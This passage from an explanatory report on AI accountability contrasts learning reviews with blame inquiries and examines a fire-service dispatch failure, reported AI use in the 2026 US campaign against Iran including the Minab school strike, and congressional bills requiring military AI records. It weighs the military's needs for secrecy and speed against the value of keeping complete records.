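An after-action review is meant to prevent the next failure. It is mainly for the people who do the work, and it depends on them to volunteer what the log doesn't contain. For example, they might explain that officers never open the second screen because it takes a minute to load. An accountability inquiry is meant to determine whether someone failed in a duty, and its findings are for people outside the group under examination.

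Mark Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The duty officer might answer to the chief, the fire service to the city council, and the supplier to the service under their contract. A recommendation record helps the actor explain and the forum ask better questions, but it doesn't create a forum or give one any power. Even the EU AI Act's right to an explanation covers only the first part of this definition, the actor's account of its conduct.

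The two aims conflict when people think that what they say in a review will count against them. An officer who fears dismissal won't volunteer that everyone accepts the list without reading it. Civil aviation deals with this by separating the inquiries. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for investigating air accidents, makes preventing further accidents the only purpose of a safety investigation. Courts or employers handle blame separately.

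The fire service could do the same. Both inquiries would use the logs, because the system creates them even if staff won't talk. What staff say in the learning review would stay there, except for evidence of deliberate harm or falsified records. Different people should run the two inquiries, and staff should know the rules before they speak.

Separating fact-finding from discipline can also become a way to avoid accountability. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* quotes an unnamed official as saying that the Army's investigation was meant to establish the facts, and that investigating wrongdoing would have needed a different approach. The investigation recommended no discipline, and it was unclear whether the Army would examine misconduct separately.

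Even with this narrow remit, the report of nearly 400 pages offers little analysis of what to improve and conflicts with some of the soldiers' sworn statements, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army blacked out more than 50 pages, so it may have drawn lessons that the public can't see. A wounded officer has asked for an outside investigation. An organisation that limits one inquiry to learning should say who will conduct the inquiry into responsibility, and when.

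### Dividing responsibility

Four parties had a hand in what happened to Building 217. The records bear on all of them but leave something open about each.

| Party | What the records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the software supplier | Dropping buildings with missing data was the default setting, and the manual says so | Whether the manual's warning was clear enough |
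| Data owner: the planning department | It cancelled the old use code and entered no new one for 11 months | Whether it knew that the fire service relied on the code |
| Deploying organisation: the fire service | The head of fire prevention approved rule set 7 and received the count of 40 every day | How much follow-up was realistic with the staff available |
| Decider: the duty officer | The officer accepted five buildings in 12 seconds, and Building 217 was not among them | Whether a careful officer would have asked about unscored buildings |

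On this evidence, the fire service bears most of the responsibility, because it adopted a rule that removed buildings without a check and had the information to notice this. The planning department bears some of the responsibility too, and the officer's quick approval is a separate problem.

Someone could reasonably divide the responsibility differently, because a log can show who did what and when but not what each party owed the others. Those duties depend on contracts, job descriptions and law, which sometimes don't specify them. If the contract made the supplier responsible for checking that its default settings were safe for this use, the supplier's share would grow even though the log stayed the same. Records can also be incomplete. If the service had lost the approval entry for rule set 7, it might be impossible to determine who had chosen the rule.

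The AI system can't take a share of the responsibility, because it can't justify its conduct to a forum or face consequences. According to Just Security, a group of more than 100 governments adopted the non-binding principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" in United Nations discussions on autonomous weapons.

### AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

Military targeting is the hardest current case because the consequences are the most serious, decisions are made the fastest, and the people who hold the records have strong reasons not to release them.

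Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed on the record that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the American campaign against Iran, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration that one of these tools, a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok, had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System that helped deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

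Other details rest on unnamed sources. Lyngaas reported in May, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that Anthropic's Claude had sifted data to flag possible targets. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds and ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. No public record shows how long anyone spent on a single target, and the average doesn't show it either, because many teams worked at once.

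### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News's count of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children killed, and Iranian state media at least 168. The United States initially denied striking the area. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible.

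Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, based on more than two dozen anonymous current and former officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays Bloomberg's account that the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images showed that by 2017 walls separated the school from the military base. Some analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database.

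The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images in which the school did not appear. Images taken seven years before the strike would date from 2019, but an image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. Perhaps the staff's images were older or less sharp than reported. Any good provenance record would contain the date and identifier of the image they used, which would resolve the discrepancy.

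| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| American forces used AI tools in the campaign | Named officials, one of them under oath |
| The United States hit the school | Preliminary Pentagon finding that NPR confirmed. The Pentagon has not published it |
| The database listed the school as a military site | Unnamed officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence | Press reports |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Unnamed officials. How it contributed is not public |
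| An AI system chose the school by itself | No public evidence |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* describes AI as part of a process that people ran and that had wrong information about the site. Cooper says people still made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

In the fire example, if the targeting database held the wrong classification and nobody involved in the strike knew better, the cause was an outdated source. If the display warned that the classification was old and someone approved the strike anyway, the cause was an ignored warning, and the commanders bear more of the responsibility. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the date when somebody last established the site's use, any score or rank that Maven gave it, a copy of what the commander saw, and the time available.

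A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that operators and their commanders, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. The Pentagon's earlier principle was broader. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2020 commitment under which personnel remain responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as using it. The broader wording fits Minab better, because the reported failures began years before any operator saw the target. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, said in Lyngaas's article that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. To answer that, they would need to know what the commander could see about the source and age of that information.

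The Pentagon's investigation began in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike. By October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. In Bovens's terms, the families and Congress don't yet have the explanation they need to ask questions or pass judgement.

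### The bills before Congress

At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They were concerned that targeting may move faster than people can check it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. By then, senators had introduced several bills on military AI, and both chambers had drafted rules for the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Just Security compared the texts in July.

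| Text | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Senator Kelly's bill, section 3(b)(5) | Keeping records that relate to targeting decisions |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill, section 3(c)(6) | Documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI |
| Senator Schiff's bill, sections 3(b)(1)(B) and 6(f)(4) | A named commander who is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and repositories of incidents and system failures |
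| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | A repository of failures of autonomous weapons and military AI |
| House defence bill, section 1502 | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | New Pentagon policy on auditability, traceability and accountability, among other things |

The House's section 1524 comes closest to covering recommendations. It would extend Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank calls this a "big change".

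Just Security finds that the senators' bills give little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision. "Records relating to targeting decisions" could mean the full history of a target or a list of approved strikes. Another weakness is that the repositories depend on someone recognising a failure. If Maven passed on an old classification as its designers intended, the operators might not have reported a fault.

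Both chambers also want to compel the release of the Minab report. The House text would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. A fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid, because the 30-day deadline has no force while the Pentagon says the investigation continues.

None of these provisions is law yet, and the negotiators can still change or remove any of them. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future in mid-November as uncertain. In early December, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that the bill was in final negotiations and that party leaders might combine it with a government funding bill.

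### Secrecy and speed

The military has serious reasons to resist detailed records. A record of where targeting information came from can reveal which satellite or informant supplied it. Scores and thresholds would help an enemy learn what the system overlooks. Foreign spies would want access to a central store of such records, and a leak would do more damage if the store were more complete. Even Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some AI capabilities when immediate disclosure could endanger national security.

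Speed also has value, because a commander who decides faster than the enemy has an advantage and a mobile missile launcher may be gone in minutes. Retired general Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, says AI gives commanders huge numbers of data points in a more coherent form. Faster analysis could also protect civilians if it helps commanders understand who is near a target. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours oversight, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine against controls that constrain AI unnecessarily.

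Secrecy is mainly a reason to limit who may read a record. The military can seal a complete record and open it only to cleared investigators and congressional committees, as it already does with comparable intelligence. If it keeps no record, even its own investigators lose that evidence. A sealed record could still leak, which is a good reason to split the records between separate systems and keep sources' names out of the main one.

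The need for speed is a much stronger reason to limit review before a strike than to limit recording. Software can store the data version, the score and a copy of the screen without taking any of an operator's time. Only the fields that a person must fill in cause delay, and a few of those can wait until after the strike, much as ICD 206 lets agencies complete their sourcing after a crisis. Some checks are fast enough to run on every target, even at a thousand targets a day. A program could hold back any site whose use was last confirmed longer ago than a set limit. Someone would then have to look at a recent image of each site held back, but that delay is usually easy to justify for a fixed site like a building, which will still be there an hour later.
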